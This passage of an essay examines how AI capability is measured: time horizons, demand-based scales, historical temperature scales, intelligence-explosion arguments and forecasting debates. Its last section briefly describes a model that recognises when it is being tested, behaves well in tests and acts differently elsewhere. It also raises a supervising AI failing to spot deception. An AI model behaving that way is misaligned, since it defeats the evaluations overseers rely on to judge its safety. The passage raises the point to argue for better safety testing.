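The middle and last columns describe the same models doing the same tasks, but a graph of the middle column is a straight line, which looks like steady improvement, while a graph of the last column curves steeply upwards, which looks like explosive growth.

Treating minutes of time horizon as units of capability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that single update added 426, more than all earlier progress combined. Measured in doublings, it added only 1.3, compared with 8.2 for the progress from one minute to 293.

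Lewis suggests that the curve is exponential because the time a person needs rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. A child can learn a times table in days, but an adult who has not studied mathematics might need years to answer a question from a doctoral exam. If so, a steady rise in ability will always produce an exponential rise in task length, for people as well as for AI.

The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than the contractors it hired on tasks taken from METR's own code. If everyone METR timed had taken twice as long, every horizon would be twice as long, but each doubling would still happen on the same date. The rate of doubling is therefore more reliable than any statement that AI can do "a day's work".

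There is still a good argument for counting hours. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can do a week's work unsupervised may be worth far more than one that can do a morning's. Hours work well as a ratio scale for the length of tasks, but it is misleading to treat them as a ratio scale for intelligence.

The fitted curve can also wrongly lower a model's measured ability when the model makes fewer mistakes. When Lewis changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed all the short tasks it had failed, its horizon fell by about 25%. The change made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

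Lewis uses a similar point to question the 2024 acceleration, which appeared in both the Epoch index and the time horizon. In Epoch's data, benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the mathematics, coding and long reasoning that the new models were built for. METR's longer tasks also seem to separate models more sharply than the very short ones. Steady progress could therefore look faster on both measures as models reached the sharper tests. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, since the index may have corrected properly for the sharper benchmarks, but two measures can agree because they share a fault.

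### Can there be a jump without units?

If AI capability can only be ranked, it is unclear what a jump would be. A ranking shows that a new model beats the last one, but not by how much. Counting how many places a model gains doesn't help, because that depends on how often companies release models. A company that holds back a strong system for a year and then releases it gains one place, but it could gain a hundred by releasing a hundred small improvements along the way.

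AI Impacts measures a jump in years of earlier progress. The result still depends on the scale used to measure ability, because the method extends the old trend on that scale. In its example, the technology that went from 600 units to 800 made a jump of 95 years. If we take the logarithm of every value and extend that trend instead, the jump is about 81 years. A scale that squeezed together everything between 600 and 800 could eliminate the jump.

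We can still identify a jump without a full interval scale, as long as we can tell which of two gaps is larger. Lewis gives the example of democracy. Nobody has a good unit for it, but the gap between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. In the same way, we can call a step in AI capability a jump if it is much larger than the steps around it on every scale that anyone has a reason to use. The 95-year example passes this test on the two scales tried here, but a difference of one or two points on the Epoch index probably would not.

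Even a large jump in a score may have an uninteresting cause. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* discusses FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. If a new model solves 60 more of them than the last one, its score is 20 percentage points higher. The new model may be better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one trick that solves 60 similar problems. We can't tell which from the score alone, but we can find out by looking at which problems it solved.

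A claim that a network has gained a new mechanism doesn't depend on the scale used to measure performance. For example, networks that developed induction heads gained a new way of using earlier text, and researchers could establish this by examining and altering the networks.

### Scales based on what tasks demand

Krakauer's components and the Epoch index both depend on which models and tests go into the calculation. The ADeLe Team, which has built an alternative, explains why this is a problem. If every model in a group has some ability, or none does, that ability explains none of the differences between them, so the analysis can't detect it. A component can therefore appear or vanish because the group has changed, and this may account for some of the changes Krakauer found.

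Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead measure what tasks demand. They wrote 18 scales, each for one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding of other minds. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more, and each level has a description and three example questions. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's.

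One of their examples is the Sally-Anne test for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. The test might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Microsoft's *ADeLe* defines a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. We should expect the model to fail, because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the question demands 4. Its surpluses on the other scales do not help. The four-axis index, by contrast, adds abilities, so a surplus in one can make up for a shortage in another.

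Adding a stronger model to the study does not alter these levels, and researchers can use the scales to see what a new method has changed. Among the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while reasoning models gained in logic, mathematics, abstraction and understanding other minds. The approach also helps explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another because the second demands more.

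The strongest evidence for the scales is that they help to predict results on unfamiliar tasks. Given one question that GPT-4o answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the prediction method rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly 88% of the time for kinds of task it had already seen, and 85% of the time for new kinds. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

These scales do not restore a single order, since two models can each be ahead on some of the 18. It's also hard to know whether the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the one from 4 to 5, because descriptions and examples show which level is higher better than they show by how much. The scales include only abilities their designers thought of. A machine with an entirely new kind of ability would just succeed at questions that its results on the scales suggested it would fail. We would at least know that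 something was missing, but the 15 models with published ability profiles date from early 2025 or before, and the ADeLe Team is asking others to help update the method for stronger ones.

### How temperature outgrew the mercury thermometer

Physicists once had the same difficulty with heat. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, compares thermometers filled with different liquids, each set to read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water.

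| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Thermometers filled with the three liquids all show the same bath as hotter, but they give different values for how much hotter it is. An eighteenth-century physicist had to assume that one liquid expanded evenly as it warmed to get equal degrees, just as Epoch's researchers had to make an assumption about their curve.

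Thermometers also failed outside a certain range. Johann Gmelin recorded −120 degrees Fahrenheit in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, but the mercury in his thermometer had frozen and shrunk. In 1837, the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured mercury's freezing point with a device that turns heat into electric current, which he had checked against an air thermometer. The device read −40.5 degrees Celsius, and six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree. Air, alcohol and electric current respond to heat in different ways, so the agreement was good evidence that the instruments were measuring the same thing.

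The potter Josiah Wedgwood tried to extend the temperature scale upwards in 1782. Clay shrinks when it is fired, so he used the shrinkage of small clay pieces to measure the heat of a kiln. He later linked his degrees to Fahrenheit's through the expansion of silver, which he could compare with mercury at low temperatures and with clay at high ones. His conversion put copper's melting point at 4,587 degrees Fahrenheit, while the modern figure is 1,984. One clay reading also put silver's melting point above copper's, although silver melts at a lower temperature. A bad extension of a scale can therefore get the order of the things measured wrong, as well as the differences between them.

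Critics replaced Wedgwood's scale with others based on platinum, air and melting ice. According to the NYU notes, Chang thinks each of these was as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another. Chang describes two conditions for extending a scale. The new instrument must agree with the old one where both work, and its readings must fit whatever people already know about the new range. Thermodynamics later gave these instruments a common theory and, according to Machin's *Evolution of temperature measurement*, placed thermometry "onto a sound physical footing".

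In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman took the stricter view that a concept is nothing more than the operations we use to measure it. The distance to a star, which we can't measure with a ruler, is therefore a different concept from the distance to a goalpost. On this view, a new kind of AI test would always measure a new kind of intelligence. Chang answers that measurement is only part of a concept's meaning. Potters knew that some kilns were hotter than others before anyone could measure the heat, which is why they wanted Wedgwood's scale. Similarly, we can recognise that a system has solved a harder problem than its predecessor before we have a test that covers both.

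The history of temperature shows that a common scale can survive a change of method, but this is less likely for intelligence. When two objects touch, heat flows from the hotter to the colder, so their order doesn't depend on which thermometer we use. No similar process ranks two minds when each is better at different tasks. AI also has few reference points like the freezing and boiling of water, which anyone can use to check an instrument.

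AI benchmarks are also less independent than thermometers. Developers train models to do well on popular tests, and test designers choose questions that separate the current models, whereas mercury behaves the same whether or not people use it to measure heat. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones.

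People may also never agree on what they want to measure. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* contrasts temperature with quality of life, whose meaning nobody can standardise in the same way. Intelligence seems closer to quality of life, at least when we compare systems overall. Narrower abilities, such as finding a hidden rule or proving a theorem, are more likely to get a stable scale.

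A theory could still change this, as thermodynamics did. Lewis thinks the best hint of such a theory is the scaling laws that relate a model's training to how well it predicts text. These laws are regular, and prediction error is a real quantity that we can measure before and after a change of method. But prediction error is related to intelligence much as reaction time is in people. Cleverer people tend to react slightly faster, but someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as clever.

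## What a break would do to forecasts of AI

Anyone who extends a trend in AI scores assumes that the scores will still measure the same ability on the date being predicted. A new kind of mind could make that assumption false, and how much this would weaken the forecast would depend on the sense in which the new mind was "not comparable" with earlier ones. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion is a useful test case because we can see which of its separate steps fails.

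### Where Chalmers's series would stop

In Chalmers's series, AI+ must be more intelligent than every human, and each later machine must exceed its maker by at least δ. Suppose there is no ranking by intelligence between minds on opposite sides of a break. If the break falls between humans and advanced machines, none of those machines is AI+, whatever it can do, and a forecast of when AI+ will arrive has no definite meaning. If the break falls later, the series ends there, because the next machine is not more intelligent than the one that designed it.

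If minds beyond the break do rank higher, but no unit covers both sides, AI+ makes sense again, and every machine can outrank its maker. But δ has no meaning across the break, so we can't conclude that enough steps will add up to AI++, the level far above humans. After hearing Chalmers speak, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that telling AI from AI+ or AI++ requires a quantitative measure of intelligence. He is right about AI++, but AI+ requires only a ranking.

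The argument still holds if the gap is only very large. Chalmers suggests that about a hundred generations might be enough. At a gain of 10% per generation, a hundred generations would multiply intelligence by nearly 14,000, and closing a millionfold gap would take only 145.

A break also threatens Chalmers's fallback argument, in which a self-improving capacity G, such as programming, raises another capacity H. The argument requires only that G "loosely tracks" H, meaning that for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. If no amount of programming skill produces reflexive consciousness, programming could improve explosively without it. Chalmers answers that a machine strong in G may be able to build a machine with H even if it lacks H itself. Evolution is an encouraging precedent because it produced reflective minds without being able to reflect.

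A machine would be no less powerful if we couldn't rank it. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour for this argument, and points out that systems whose outputs seem superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent.

### Naming the quantity that grows

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad writes that a singularity hypothesis has to name a quantity and claim that its growth will accelerate and lead to a fundamental break in human history. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines may come close to the human level, but he doubts the claims about growth.

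Many versions of the hypothesis require growth faster than exponential. In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model of world population, which predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Population grew very fast for much of the twentieth century, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

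He also gives several reasons to expect AI to slow down. Good ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit but the rest can't speed up, the whole gets at most ten times faster. Chips face physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. Finally, he thinks forecasts of such extraordinary growth need extraordinary evidence.

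Thorstad's remaining doubt is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

Whether progress is linear depends on the unit. In chess ratings, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad is right that believers in an explosion must say what is exploding, but sceptics who call progress linear must also say what they are measuring.

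He also criticises Chalmers's use of Alan Turing to support the proportionality thesis. Turing is a single example from the start of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. Many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers, so the example concerns design skill more than intelligence.

The sevenfold acceleration in pretraining loss since early 2026 suggests that ideas for improving AI are not running out yet. But Thorstad's objection to the Turing example also applies here, because fast progress at one point on a curve does not show that it will last for many generations. He accepts that one or more sudden leaps could in theory lead to superintelligence, but asks for evidence that they are likely.

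### How often technologies have jumped

History provides a starting estimate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to book production. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. They called a jump robust if the old trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out from it.

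| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| Over 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| Over 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) found 14 large, robust jumps, which came from ten events. These jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, so a single trend would have roughly a 2% chance of one in twenty years. But they accounted for about 14% of all progress. The rate and the share are both probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jump equal to even ten years of progress, but neither included language models.

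Jumps often came with a change in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic set a record for the highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance. That record was 140 years ahead of the trend, and afterwards the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. If this pattern holds for AI, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards.

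The size of some jumps depends heavily on how they are measured. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words. For short messages, this was equal to about two thousand years of progress at the previous rate, but a ship was still faster for anything over about 1,400 words.

Other jumps are predictable. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must begin coasting at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Anyone who had followed the steady improvement of rockets could have predicted that the speed record would jump as soon as one could fly that far. Similarly, steady gains in AI's accuracy on each step of a proof can let us predict that it will soon complete much longer proofs.

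All these jumps occurred on measures that still worked afterwards. The study therefore gives a base rate for jumps, but not for breaks that would make old and new systems incomparable.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how far such history applies to AI. Christiano expects progress to be fairly continuous. He thinks that valuable technologies usually take a lot of work, and that the prospect of large returns attracts many people to do it. He therefore expects someone to build a slightly worse version of any important system before anyone builds the system itself. In his view, the Wright brothers could surprise the world because their aircraft was not yet worth much.

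Yudkowsky agrees that inventions often take a lot of work, but he doesn't agree that this makes progress smooth. In the written discussion between Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, he argues that a few dozen people can sometimes do the essential work and that an invention does not always have useful predecessors. He thinks AI may cross a threshold of generality, after which it can apply its reasoning to almost any subject. Humans seem to have done something like this, since we can do particle physics even though nothing in our evolution prepared us for it.

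Christiano responds to the comparison with apes by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers try to make AI useful. An AI system well short of human ability could therefore be far more useful than a chimpanzee would be in a laboratory.

Rohin Shah, another researcher in the discussion, would start from a probability of about 5% that AI has a sudden, enormous impact, because he assumes that about one technology in twenty has had one. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger replied that a base rate for all technologies is of little use once we know which one we are dealing with. Most shops don't sell books, for example, but we can still expect to find one in a bookshop. Shah said he would not use the 5% figure for something like the discovery of nuclear energy, but he saw no reason to think general intelligence was so different from what neural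 networks were already doing.

Yudkowsky and Shah disagree about whether general intelligence needs a new mechanism. Language models have since improved greatly by extending the same basic approach, which favours Shah's view that it doesn't. But Yudkowsky could say that AI has not yet reached the threshold.

### The wager on a gold medal

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed on and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano also gave AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

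Yudkowsky won. Willison (2025) reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's and OpenAI's models both scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Each solved the first five problems but missed the sixth, which was the hardest. OpenAI said its model used only general-purpose techniques, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

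Christiano had worked out in advance how much a loss should shift people's trust from him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had given twice the probability to an AI winning gold, so a reader who had trusted them equally could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, or 67% to 33%. If no AI had won gold, the same rule would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1. But Christiano later said that it would be reasonable to change one's mind much less, since neither of them had thought about the question carefully.

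He expected an AI gold medal to raise his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he thought it would not settle the main dispute, because so few people had worked on theorem-proving that there was almost no trend to extend. Under his theory, he expected smooth progress mainly in fields where many people work.

The medal is awarded for reaching a threshold score. A commenter pointed out that the five easiest problems in 2015 suited machines, so a specialised program might have won gold that year with no general mathematical ability. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that the baseline was already high and distinguished results that would create hype from those that would tell us something new. AI had reached silver-medal standard the year before, so someone who believed in continuous progress might also have expected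 gold by 2025.

### Crossing the human range

Yudkowsky has also argued that an AI that had just caught up with the slowest person would overtake Einstein soon afterwards. He reasons that the slowest and cleverest people have brains of nearly the same design, so they should be close together on a scale that includes mice and superintelligences.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, compares human brains to a yard of rocket cars that look alike. Some do hundreds of miles an hour, while others barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Repairing a broken one takes an afternoon because the hard work of designing a rocket car is already done. Someone building a first car from scratch can't expect to go from two miles an hour to hundreds so easily. Harmful mutations may similarly explain much of the variation in human intelligence. If they do, the similarity between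 brains is little evidence of how hard it is to design a better one.

We can test the claim directly by timing how long AI took to go from beginner to expert. We only have to rank groups of people by skill and find the date on which AI passed each one. The figures below come from AI Impacts (2020) and the organization's other pages on the range of human performance.

| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
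|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Labelling images | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

Progress can still speed up near the top of human ability. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that in six months Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to beating the world's best.

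General AI might also cross the human range faster than game programs did. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) notes that chess programs gained 30 to 60 rating points from each doubling of hardware. Her very rough estimate for people is 300 points per doubling of brain size. A reader adds that much of the gap between a beginner and a champion comes from practice, so the range of general intelligence may be much narrower than the range of chess skill.

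AI has recently progressed much faster in mathematics than it did in any of the games in the table. In 2020, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could barely add three-digit numbers, and five years later AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is not instant, but it is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture than the fifty years chess took.

### Forecasts stated as outcomes

Some forecasts don't need a common scale. In June 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute used the milestone of AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

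To check whether AI has reached this milestone, we can compare it with accountants at accounting and with translators at translation. We don't have to decide how much each job counts towards intelligence, because AI has to outperform people at all of them. We still need a standard within each job, such as how to balance a doctor's speed against accuracy, but people in each profession already have some idea of what good work is.

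Because the condition covers every occupation, the date depends on the last one in which AI overtakes people. AI could overtake people in nearly all office work years before the condition is met.

Small changes in the outcome being forecast can also move the predicted date a long way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Much of the 69-year difference may come from the time it takes to put a technology to use, but rewording the same question can also shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

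A clear outcome makes a forecast easier to check, but someone who gets a date by extending the Epoch index is still relying on a common scale. A break could bring the outcome much earlier or later than the trend suggests. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends. They also suggest choosing in advance events that would make planners reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help.

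### Deriving general relativity from 1911

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed something close to a test for a new capacity. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

The test requires more than ordinary problem-solving because the system would have to find a new way of thinking about gravity, with no worked example in its training. Deutsch believes this sort of creativity separates people from other computers. Physicists could recognise success without a common scale by comparing the system's equations with Einstein's and checking whether they explained the known oddity in Mercury's orbit.

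The test would be hard to run fairly. A single modern footnote in a scanned book could give the answer away, and so could a question that revealed which puzzle was worth solving. A failure might be due to a lack of training data, since far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on. Researchers could check for this by testing whether the same system can make easier discoveries from soon after the cut-off.

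Even a clear success would not prove that the system had gained its ability suddenly, because deriving the whole theory is a pass-or-fail task, which can hide gradual improvement. The evidence for a new mechanism would be stronger if systems built one way failed however large they were, while a different method succeeded with the same texts and computing power. Einstein derived the theory himself, so a pass would show that AI could match him in this respect, but would not show that it could exceed human ability.

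### Whether safety evidence carries over

If later systems work differently from earlier ones, tests that found the earlier ones safe may be weak evidence that the later ones are safe. Thorstad raises this problem for safety work aimed at distant threats. Expert systems reason with explicit logical rules, and methods for making them safe might be largely irrelevant to today's neural networks. Whatever replaces those networks could make current methods obsolete too.

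If a model does nothing dangerous in 3,000 tests that resemble real use, its developer can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%. That figure applies only to this model. The developer can reasonably expect something similar from a slightly larger model with the same training, but a model that works by a new mechanism could fail in ways that none of the tests covered. The tests might also stop measuring the same thing, because a model that has learned to recognise when it is being tested could behave well in every test and differently elsewhere.

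Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" that would prevent people from building more advanced AI until they understood the risks. Chalmers worries that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so a more intelligent system would probably exist by the time the nanny was ready. Even if the two systems could not be ranked overall, the nanny might be weaker at a skill it needed to supervise the other, such as spotting deception.

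If capability jumps without a new mechanism, old evidence is more likely to stay relevant, but there is less time to gather new evidence. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. A new mechanism can appear with hardly any change in the overall score, as induction heads did. A developer who repeated safety tests only after a jump in capability would miss such a mechanism, so a change of training method is a reason to repeat them even when benchmark scores have barely changed.
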